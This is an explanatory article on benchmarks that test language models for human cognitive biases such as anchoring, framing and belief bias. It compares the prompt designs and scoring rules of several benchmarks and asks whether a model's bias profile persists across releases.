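# Cognitive-bias benchmarks for language models: whether bias fingerprints last across releases and what they show

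## Cognitive biases and how language models came to be tested for them

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard of rationality, such as the rules of logic or probability. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for decades, and *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) puts the number documented at over 180. Since about 2022, researchers have given psychologists' experiments on human biases to large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT.

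A cognitive-bias benchmark is a fixed set of such experiments, rewritten as prompts for a model, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers often treat one model's scores across many biases as its fingerprint, a pattern that distinguishes it from other models. But developers often replace their models, and it is far from clear that the pattern persists in the new versions or that it reveals much about how a model behaves outside the test.

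### Five biases and the standards they break

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. Someone who sees a used car advertised at $12,000 will tend to think it worth more than someone who sees the same car at $8,000. That isn't obviously a mistake, because an asking price carries some information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) used a number from a wheel of fortune instead. Subjects watched the wheel spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The effect is an error by the standards of probability, because the spin is no evidence about the United Nations and so should not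 change the estimate.

People also judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, which Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. A shy, tidy man strikes most people as a librarian, even where farmers far outnumber librarians. In one experiment, subjects read personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds before reading a sketch are multiplied by a factor for how strongly the sketch points to an engineer rather than a lawyer. That factor is the same in both conditions, so the final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. Instead, the two sets of subjects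 gave essentially the same answers, and both put the probability at 50% even when a sketch contained nothing relevant.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by the number of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group read the same programmes described by the number of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people die. Neither choice is wrong on its own, but together they violate consistency, the requirement that a preference should not reverse when only the wording changes.

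Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losing something more heavily than gaining the same thing. A fan may refuse to sell a concert ticket for $200 even though she would never have bought it for $100. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe a market in which half the students in a class received a coffee mug. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Kahneman and his coauthors estimate that, for modest sums of money, losses weigh about twice as much as gains.

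The standard for bets is expected value, the sum of each outcome times its probability. A coin toss that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50. Someone who counts the loss double gets 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −$2.50 and declines. This standard is easier to dispute than the others, since a cautious person can turn down a favourable bet without being confused. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, noted that recent literature had questioned the mug evidence too.

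Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true rather than by whether it follows from the premises. A voter shows this bias when she accepts a weak argument for a policy she already favours. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed. One of the arguments runs roughly like this: nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises establish only that some cigarettes are not addictive. The students accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time, whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when the argument was valid and 8% when it was not.

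Calling any of this a bias assumes that the standard is the right one, and psychologists disagree about that. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought the underlying shortcuts were usually effective. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that they help people decide in complex or uncertain situations. Sarah Fabi and Thilo Hagendorff extended his argument in 2022 by proposing to build such biases into algorithms deliberately, to speed up their decisions. Talboy and Fuller reject that proposal and point out that ignoring how common a disease is can lead to a wrong diagnosis and needless treatment.

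### How a language model is made and used

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, which can include descriptions of the experiments above. Finetuning then turns the model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later training.

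To generate text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Temperature*, a guide from the model developer Cohere, describes 0 as the setting that always yields the same output. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about a sunny day and the sky. At a temperature of 2, its completions included "listening to old radio static" as well as the usual "blue".

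Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives option A 60% and option B 40% at a temperature of 1. It then chooses A about 69% of the time at 0.5, about 55% at 2, and always at 0. A bias test at temperature 0 therefore turns a mild preference into a unanimous answer, and a small change between model versions can reverse that answer if it moves A's probability from 51% to 49%.

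Developers train many current systems, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. A model can use these steps to work through Bayes' rule, for example, before giving a number. Testers also lose control of the temperature setting. NYU tells its users that reasoning models do not support it and to adjust the amount of reasoning instead.

### The first experiments

The early tests used models that are now outdated, but they set the pattern for later work. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on hundreds of billions of words. They gave it 12 classic problems as prompts, at temperature 0. One problem describes a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank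 teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option cannot be more probable than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 chose the second, as people tend to.

It answered six of the 12 problems correctly and all 12 in a way that Binz and Schulz classed as human-like. That standard was easy to meet, because a response counted as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake people commonly make. On questions with one right answer and one typical error, the model could fail only by choosing a third option that the researchers had added.

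Binz and Schulz also questioned the result, because GPT-3's training text probably included the famous problems and small changes led it to wrong answers. In one puzzle, the solver sees four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K. In another problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and the other 85% were green, yet GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%.

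To avoid famous texts, they also gave the model over 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 versions beat chance, and it fell short of human performance. They then checked that version for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in human choices. Three appeared: a framing effect, a preference for certain outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and too much weight on differences between small probabilities. The other three did not, and this pattern of present and absent biases is a small example of a bias fingerprint.

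Machine-learning researchers also tested models for biases in logical reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported that both humans and models judged the validity of syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic, much as Evans and his colleagues had found with students. Hobbyists also posted quick experiments on AI forums in these years, usually with a few prompts and one family of models.

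In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 showed four effects known from human psychology, including the distance effect (numbers far apart are easier to compare), but not anchoring. OpenAI released GPT-4 while the researchers were writing the paper, and they suggested studying next whether the effects would be larger or smaller in the new model.

Talboy and Fuller gave the same prompts to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March and August 2023. On a question about the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, ChatGPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule correctly in March but answered wrongly in August, while Bard was wrong in March and right in August. Bard's choice in a disease problem also changed with the framing in March but was consistent in August. The article discusses only one answer per prompt on each date, so a model update and random variation between answers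 explain these differences equally well. Each session also began with an instruction to imagine being a human without reference materials, which may have encouraged human errors. Later benchmarks cover more biases with far more prompts.

### Fingerprints, and four senses of "stable"

Those benchmarks give each model a score for every bias tested, which measures how strongly its answers follow the expected bias. A model's list of scores is its bias vector, and a fingerprint is a bias vector treated as characteristic of that model or its family. Treating it this way assumes that the vector is stable, which can mean four things.

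A vector is stable across repeated questions if the same model gets nearly the same scores when given the same prompts again. It is stable across wordings if the scores stay nearly the same when testers reword the problems. Stability across training runs is harder to observe because a developer must train a model twice with the same data and recipe, changing only random details such as the starting values of the parameters. A vector is stable across releases if its scores stay nearly the same between successive versions that a developer makes available under separate names or dates.

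An invented example shows how these can differ. A company sells an assistant, Alder 1, and later replaces it with Alder 2. Scores run from 0, where the cue has no effect, to 1, where it determines every answer.

| Test | Anchoring | Framing | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1, original prompts | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Alder 1, same prompts a week later | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Alder 1, same problems in new words | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
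| Alder 1 retrained from scratch, original prompts | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Alder 2, original prompts | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Alder 1 and Alder 2 show similar biases on the original prompts because the company made both by finetuning the same pretrained model. A tester who ran only those prompts would report a fingerprint that lasts across releases. But when the prompts are reworded, framing replaces anchoring as the strongest bias, so the lasting pattern is specific to the original wording. The retrained model has an entirely different profile, so the company's data and recipe do not determine the pattern.

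GPT-3 is a real example of the same split. At temperature 0, its answer to the card puzzle was repeatable by design, but reordering the cards was enough to change it. Poor repeatability also limits what anyone can conclude from other comparisons. If Alder 1's anchoring score had moved by 0.3 within a week, a shift of 0.3 between Alder 1 and Alder 2 would be very weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

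Talboy and Fuller wrote for consultants who bring language models into workplaces, and they advised using the models to support decisions but never as the final decision-maker. Someone who followed that advice would still have to pick a model, and the paper's March 2023 results could have misled them by August. Bard's choices depended on framing in March, but by August the same prompts no longer showed this effect.

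Developers kept training larger models and released new reasoning systems in the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But research summaries tend to leave out version numbers. For example, the review of earlier work in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) attributes belief bias to "LLMs" in general, although each experiment behind that statement tested particular models at a particular time.

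## How a bias test is built and scored

Talboy and Fuller collected one answer per prompt on each date. Later benchmarks give each model thousands of prompts and convert the answers into bias scores. These scores depend as much on the scoring rule as on the prompts. For example, a model that answers at random appears perfectly unbiased under one of the rules below and more biased than any real model under another.

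### Pairs of prompts with and without the cue

One way to test for a bias is to ask a model the same question twice. The control prompt asks it plainly, and the treatment prompt is identical except for an added cue that researchers expect to cause the bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs and gave them to 20 models.

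The researchers started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and ranked them by how many publications on Google Scholar mentioned each one in connection with management. The benchmark covers the 30 most discussed biases for which they could devise a separate test. They excluded prejudice, which ranked first with 16,800 publications, because they saw no clear way to test a language model for it.

For anchoring, both prompts tell the model to imagine being a manager who must allocate some resource, and both offer 11 options from 0% to 100%. The control prompt just asks for a level. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a percentage that a program draws at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details of each pair of prompts based on one of 200 scenarios, which cover eight management jobs in each of 25 industry groups. In one scenario, a marketing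 manager at a telecommunications company sets the budget for promoting a new service package on social media. GPT-4o wrote the shared details once and the software copied them into both prompts, so that only the cue differs. There are five pairs for each combination of the 200 scenarios and 30 biases, or 30,000 pairs in total. The researchers read 300 of the pairs and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

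The tested model answers the two prompts in separate calls. It can reason in writing before it chooses an option, and another call to the same model then extracts the option number from that answer. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to 0. They also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, since language models tend to favour certain list positions.

In its most common form, the score for one pair is:

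m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ is the treatment answer. The factor k is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score indicates the expected bias. Each pair's score lies between −1 and 1, and a model's score for a bias is the average over the 1,000 pairs for that bias.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reuses the benchmark and quotes a treatment prompt with the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Suppose a model allocates 40% without that question and 60% with it. A high anchor such as 74% is expected to raise the allocation, so k is −1 and the score is −1 × (40 − 60) / 60 = 0.33. If the model allocated 40% both times, the score would be 0. If its allocation fell to 20% with the question, the score would be −1 × (40 − 20) / 40 = −0.5.

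Dividing by the larger answer makes the same shift score higher when the answers are low. A model whose answer moves from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while one whose answer moves from 70% to 90% scores 0.22, although the anchor shifted both by 20 points. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of whether longer reasoning reduces bias, divides by the length of the scale instead, so both models would score 0.2. It also averages ten answers to each prompt before comparing them, so that one stray answer doesn't determine the score.

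Malberg and colleagues also have a more general formula, which replaces each answer with its distance from a reference point y:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

This helps when the expected direction depends on the cue. For example, an anchor of 20% should pull a 40% allocation down, and an anchor of 74% should pull it up. With 74 as the reference point for both answers and k set to 1, the 40% answer is 34 points away and the 60% answer is 14 points away, so the score is (34 − 14) / 34 = 0.59. The same two answers scored 0.33 under the simpler formula, so a model with 0.6 for one bias and 0.3 for another is not necessarily twice as prone to the first. Scores for the same bias are safer to compare across models because they come from the same formula.

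Some of the 30 tests have no neutral prompt. The test for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, for example, uses two prompts that offer the same two options but swap which one is the current arrangement. A model shows the bias if it chooses the current arrangement both times. The swap cancels out any preference for one of the options themselves.

The loss-aversion test asks a model to choose between a sure gain and a gamble, changes only the order of the two options, and counts the model as loss averse if it takes the sure gain in both orders. The sure gain is an amount a. The gamble has a 50% chance of winning λ times a and a 50% chance of losing a, where λ is any number above 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the more profitable choice in expectation, but its expected value is (λ − 1) × a / 2, which exceeds a only when λ is above 3. If a is $100 and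 λ is 2.5, the gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $100 = $75. A model that takes the sure $100 in both orders would be counted as loss averse even though it chose the option with the higher expected value.

In the published version of their paper, Malberg and colleagues report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models. The average score over all models and biases was 0.13. Information bias, the habit of asking for more information than a decision needs, scored highest at 0.54. Framing averaged 0.41, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion 0.33. Two biases ran strongly in the opposite direction to the human one. Status quo bias averaged −0.42, and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen, averaged −0.69. The models chose change and sold losing investments more readily than people tend to.

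Individual models differ widely around these averages, which makes fingerprints seem plausible. On in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group), GPT-4o scored 0.00 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) scored 0.85. Model size does not explain such gaps in any simple way. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta released on the same day in July 2024, scored 0.02 (8B), 0.69 (70B) and 0.03 (405B) on confirmation bias.

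To rank whole models, Malberg and colleagues drop the minus signs and average the sizes of the shifts. As a baseline, they included a program that picks options at random. It averaged 0.00 with signs kept, because its upward and downward shifts cancel, but 0.54 with signs dropped. The 20 models' unsigned scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.40. Two random answers usually differ, so the unsigned score rises with inconsistency as well as with bias.

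The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the lowest unsigned score, 0.30. But it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests, so the low score doesn't show that it reasons carefully. Malberg and colleagues instead identified Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 0.31, as the least biased of the highly capable models. Three other models also scored 0.31, so its lead is small.

A model's score can also change when researchers revise the benchmark. GPT-4o's score for conservatism, the tendency to change one's beliefs too little after new evidence, was 0.33 in the 2024 preprint and 0.17 in the published version, while its anchoring and framing scores stayed at 0.60 and 0.48. The most likely reason is a change to the conservatism test or its scoring. A comparison of GPT-4o's preprint score with a later model's score on the published test would then partly reflect the change in the test.

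The model versions date from January to September 2024, so even the newest was over two years old by December 2026. None was a reasoning model.

### Scenarios written with psychologists

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used no control prompts in *The Bias is in the Details*. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios by hand, 20 to 40 for each of eight biases. In one, someone in a manual trade tries to work out the average weight of a construction tool. Software fills in the trade, the tool and the numbers from prepared lists and arithmetic rules, without a language model. It makes 25 versions of each scenario, or 5,500 in all.

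Each version then appears at five levels of detail. Level 1 has little beyond the question. Level 2 adds some context and restates the request clearly, level 3 breaks the task into steps, and level 4 describes what a good answer would look like. Level 5 adds true background information, similar to what an assistant might get from a search engine. That gives 27,500 prompts per model at a single temperature. The researchers ran 45 models, 20 of them at several temperatures between 0.2 and 0.8, and collected almost 2.9 million responses.

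Models answer in their own words, so software must identify which option they chose. It searches the response for text that closely matches one of the options, allowing for small differences in wording, then checks whether the words around each match are positive or negative. The option with the highest combined score is recorded as the model's answer. This lets a model respond much as it would to an ordinary user, but the software could misread an answer that praises an option before rejecting it. Malberg and colleagues avoid this risk by having the model extract its own choice, although a weak model can fail at that too.

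Every answer then counts as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The score, called bias resistance, is one minus the share of biased answers:

resistance = 1 − (biased answers / all answers)

An answer counts as biased if it matches the error the scenario was written to provoke. In an example that Knipper and colleagues give for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), a traveller remembers a friend's story about an emergency landing and asks whether flying or driving is safer. The biased answer is "driving". A model that had learned the wrong fact would say "driving" even without the story, so a control prompt that omits the story would distinguish that error from bias.

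Another weakness of the formula is that an unrelated answer raises resistance as much as an unbiased one. Suppose two hypothetical models each give 100 answers. The first gives 46 biased and 54 unbiased answers, for a resistance of 0.54. The second gives 36 biased answers, 24 unbiased ones and 40 that have nothing to do with the options, for a resistance of 0.64. The second model scores higher, even though 60% of its relevant answers are biased, compared with 46% of the first model's.

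Unrelated answers may have raised the anchoring score of one of Meta's small models, Llama 3.2 1B. Its resistance to anchoring was 0.643, compared with 0.535 for the larger Llama 3.2 3B. Averaged across the eight biases, however, the smaller model scored lower, at 0.453 against 0.539. It also failed to choose an option in a third of Malberg and colleagues' tests, so a high share of unrelated answers would not be surprising.

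Another possible explanation is that the 1B model's choices depend so little on the prompt that an anchor can hardly move them. Malberg and colleagues also found it less anchored than the 3B (0.15 against 0.48), and their formula needs two valid answers and gives no credit for failing to answer. Results for other small models are mixed. The 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 was more resistant than the 4B (0.651 against 0.559), but among the DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen, the 1.5B version was less resistant than the 7B (0.493 against 0.613). A count of unrelated answers for each model would show how much of the gap comes from the formula, but Knipper and colleagues' table of scores combines unrelated answers with unbiased ones.

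The 45 models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest. Models did fairly well on confirmation and availability biases and worst on representativeness. One representativeness question asks which of two men is more likely to be a photographer, and Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the one with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt. The researchers' answer key listed "either" as correct. Keys of this kind are open to dispute, since a critic could argue that clothes carry some information about jobs.

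Larger models were generally less biased, but the benefit levelled off. Within the Qwen2.5 family, average resistance to bias rose from 0.427 at half a billion parameters to 0.694 at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion. Training for reasoning seemed to help most with framing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 0.818 on framing, compared with 0.602 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B.

More detailed prompts usually helped too. Average resistance to availability bias rose from 0.722 at level 1 to 0.871 at level 4, partly because prompts at levels 3 and 4 often ask for objective, accurate or fair answers. But resistance to overattribution, which means blaming someone's character for what circumstances might explain, fell from 0.667 at level 1 to 0.523 at level 3. A model's fingerprint would therefore change shape if a tester moved from short prompts to long ones.

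The researchers also publish the scores as a ranking. Bridge-AI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases* reports that o4-mini ran at a temperature of 1.0, the lowest setting it allowed, while the other models ran between 0.2 and 0.8. Its average resistance was 0.822, against 0.821 for GPT-4.1, so its first place is weak evidence that it resists bias better. The newest models in the study came out in spring 2025, and several date from 2024.

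### Generated dilemmas with a logic check

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful once it is public, because model developers may train on it, deliberately or not. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a benchmark that can generate new questions on demand. The benchmark covers software engineering, where biases have practical consequences. For instance, an overconfident team may release code without testing it enough.

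The researchers first wrote 16 pairs of dilemmas by hand, two for each of eight biases, drawing on published accounts of developers' mistakes. Each dilemma is a first-person request for advice, about 100 words long, with options A and B. One option is clearly better by good engineering standards. One pair tests for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. In it, a developer can collect some data by hand or learn to use an unfamiliar query tool. The biased version adds that collecting the data by hand is quick, which nudges the reader towards the worse option. The unbiased version omits this remark and serves as the control prompt.

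A language model then reads two of these pairs and writes new ones in the same style. It also translates both versions of each new dilemma into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a rule that developers should prefer the option that avoids repeated manual work and the fact that option A requires such work, the computer would choose option B.

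The researchers run both programs and keep the pair only if the two reach the same decision in the same number of steps. This is meant to guarantee that the cue changes nothing of substance. They add several other filters:

- The two texts must be very similar but not identical.
- The model that wrote the pair must judge, over repeated runs, that only one version contains the intended bias and that it favours the wrong option.
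- A model must be able to reconstruct the original dilemma, at least roughly, from the Prolog program.
- The writing model must choose the same option as the program in at least four of five runs.
- The new dilemma must not closely resemble one written for a different bias.

Three models each wrote 800 accepted pairs, for a total of 2,400, or 300 for each bias. The filters rejected 14,849 other candidates, about six for every one they kept. GPT-4.1 mini had the fewest rejections, with 2,960, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the most, with 7,417.

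The logic check depends on how well the model translates the dilemma, because Prolog processes only the translation. In the hindsight-bias dilemmas, for example, the biased version reveals that a decision was followed by something like a major outage and asks whether the decision was appropriate. Some readers would treat the outage as weak evidence that it wasn't. If the model leaves the outage out of the reasoning when it translates, the programs for the two versions will match, and the check will count the outage as irrelevant only because the model assumed it was.

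Three computer scientists reviewed 120 dilemmas and found few obvious faults. By majority vote, 98.5% of their judgments on the dilemmas were favourable. They were less satisfied with the translation of dilemmas into programs, judging that 88% of the programs matched their dilemmas. The reviewers agreed with one another about 89% of the time, but they approved nearly everything, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.19.

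The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model makes different decisions on the two versions. Unlike Malberg and colleagues' score, this one has no sign, so a change away from the cue counts the same as a change towards it. Random inconsistency also counts. A model that picks the right option 90% of the time, at random, whatever the wording, would still give different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. The filter for repeated runs limits this problem for the model that wrote a dilemma, but not for the other models that answer it.

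Sovrano and colleagues tested six systems from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. The average score ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias. Rates tended to rise with complexity, measured by the number of steps in the Prolog program, and reached as much as 49%, but they didn't rise for every bias. Between the simplest dilemmas (four steps or fewer) and the most complex (more than 11), the rate rose by 34 percentage points for confirmation bias and 23 for framing, but fell by 17 for hindsight bias and 18 for hyperbolic discounting, the two biases with the highest rates overall.

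Bias rates depended heavily on which model wrote the dilemmas. Every tested system had an anchoring rate above 11% on the dilemmas from DeepSeek-R1 but almost zero on those from the two GPT models. For framing, rates ranged from 39% on DeepSeek's dilemmas to 5% on GPT-4o mini's. Sovrano and colleagues take this variation as a sign of a diverse dataset. It also means that the overall anchoring rate of 5.9% is an average of two very different results, and would have been different if other models had written the dilemmas.

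All six systems were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B. They were much less capable than the best models even when the study appeared, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for a leading model of late 2026.

### What each design gains and loses

| Benchmark | Standard of comparison | Form of the answer | Score | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
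| Malberg and colleagues | The model's answer to a matching prompt | One of 7 or 11 options | Average shift, from −1 to 1 | 0.13 on average over 30 biases |
| Knipper and colleagues | A list of biased answers | Free text | Share of answers that are not biased | 17.8% to 57.3% of answers biased, depending on the model |
| Sovrano and colleagues | The model's answer to a matching prompt | Option A or B | Share of pairs with different decisions | 5.9% to 35.3% of decisions changed, depending on the bias |

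Scores from different benchmarks can't be converted into one another. For example, anchoring is the fifth strongest of the 30 biases Malberg and colleagues tested, but the weakest of Sovrano and colleagues' eight. In Knipper and colleagues' benchmark, roughly 37% of answers to the anchoring questions were biased.

Different test designs can also produce conflicting results for the same model. At least eight models appear in both of the larger benchmarks. Of those eight, Qwen2.5 72B was the most resistant to anchoring in Knipper and colleagues' tests and the second most anchored in Malberg and colleagues'. A company choosing a model to estimate budgets would draw opposite conclusions about Qwen2.5 72B depending on which "anchoring" result it read.

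Matched pairs, in which a control prompt omits the cue, give clearer evidence that the cue caused an answer than a list of biased answers does. As *The Long Road to the Same Answer* explains, a score near zero then means that the irrelevant feature did not affect the model's choice. The choice itself may still be bad. A manager who allocates 90% of a budget to a hopeless project both with and without an anchor scores 0, which counts as no bias.

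Knipper and colleagues' prompts use a realistic response format, because people who ask an assistant for advice rarely supply an 11-point scale. Sovrano and colleagues' dilemmas read like requests a developer might type, though the model must reply in a fixed format with one of two options. Malberg and colleagues' managers are more artificial, but their 200 scenarios cover far more of working life than software engineering does.

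The simpler designs are fairly inexpensive to run. Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 on running models for their entire project. Hand-written scenarios take experts' time, which Knipper and colleagues say limits how fast the benchmark can grow. Automatic generation saves that time but needs a capable model to do the writing. Sovrano and colleagues first tried the three cheapest models available to them, and the filters rejected 99% to 100% of what those models produced.

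*CogBias* (2026) uses matched prompts with and without a trigger, and only includes tasks with a correct answer that a program can compute. A tester can then see both whether the trigger changed the model's answer and whether the change made it wrong. This excludes the many everyday decisions that have no computable answer. The benchmark covers classic biases from psychology as well as biases that arise from the way developers train assistants.

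Fresh questions make it harder to compare releases. A newer model may have seen a fixed set of questions in training, but if the tester generates new ones for it, a change in score may come from the questions, as happened when anchoring nearly disappeared on the GPT-written dilemmas. With Sovrano and colleagues' method, a tester can get around this by generating a new set and running both models on it, as long as the old model is still available.

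## From scores to a fingerprint, and how much of it is noise

Two models that answer the same questions produce two lists of scores. Deciding whether the lists match requires a measure of their similarity and an estimate of how much each list would change if the test were run again.

### Two models with the same average

Knipper and colleagues published bias vectors for 45 models, each made up of eight bias-resistance scores (higher means fewer biased answers). The table below shows five of the vectors and the mean of all 45 models. Interpretation bias means reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous situation. The prospect theory row covers avoiding a gamble with a possible loss even when it pays more on average.

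| Bias | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Mean of 45 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.630 |
| Availability | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.830 |
| Confirmation | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.882 |
| Framing | 0.810 | 0.941 | 0.590 | 0.697 | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| Interpretation | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.612 |
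| Overattribution | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.704 | 0.572 |
| Prospect theory | 0.752 | 0.806 | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.597 |
| Representativeness | 0.527 | 0.719 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.661 | 0.466 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.776 | 0.639 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have nearly the same average score, but they differ on individual biases. On overattribution, GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer 10.6% of the time and o4-mini 34.4%. One example question for that bias describes a well-qualified job candidate who seems irritable in an interview, so a recruiter has reason to care about the difference. On representativeness the order reverses, with 47.3% for GPT-4.1 and 28.1% for o4-mini.

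The tie also depends on which biases the researchers included. o4-mini would lead 0.846 to 0.811 without overattribution, and GPT-4.1 would lead 0.863 to 0.837 without representativeness.

### Correlation and distance

The usual measure of resemblance between two vectors x and y is the correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' scores on bias i, and x̄ and ȳ are the models' average scores. The result is 1 if the two profiles have exactly the same shape, 0 if their shapes are unrelated, and −1 if one is the mirror image of the other. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini correlate at 0.53.

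Distance is the other common choice:

d = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The distance between the same two models is 0.35, mostly because of overattribution and representativeness. Distance includes differences in overall level, which correlation ignores. If one model scored exactly 0.1 lower than another on all eight biases, their correlation would be 1, but the distance between them would be √(8 × 0.01), or 0.28. Correlation therefore suits someone looking for a characteristic pattern, but not someone choosing the less biased model.

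### Why unrelated models look alike

Meta released Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B a few months apart in 2024, and their vectors correlate at 0.94. That correlation alone doesn't show that a fingerprint lasted from one release to the next, because Llama 3.3 70B also correlates at 0.85 with Mistral Small 24B, a model about a third of its size from a different company, and at 0.86 with the average of all 45 models (the last column of the table).

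Some of the tests are easy for nearly every model, and others are hard for nearly every model. Average resistance is 0.882 for confirmation bias, for example, but 0.466 for representativeness. The scores of any two models that follow this pattern will therefore correlate strongly.

The remedy is to centre the scores by subtracting each bias's mean over all models before calculating the correlation. Llama 3.3 70B's confirmation score of 0.983 becomes 0.983 − 0.882 = +0.101, and its overattribution score of 0.837 becomes +0.265. The centred vector describes how the model differs from the others, which is closer to what people mean by a fingerprint. Distances between models stay the same, because centring subtracts the same number from both models' scores on each bias.

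| Pair of models | Correlation (95% interval) | Centred correlation (95% interval) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 (0.72 to 0.99) | 0.74 (0.07 to 0.95) | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B | 0.85 (0.37 to 0.97) | 0.34 (−0.48 to 0.84) | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 0.53 (−0.28 to 0.90) | 0.15 (−0.62 to 0.77) | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) | 0.89 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.23 |

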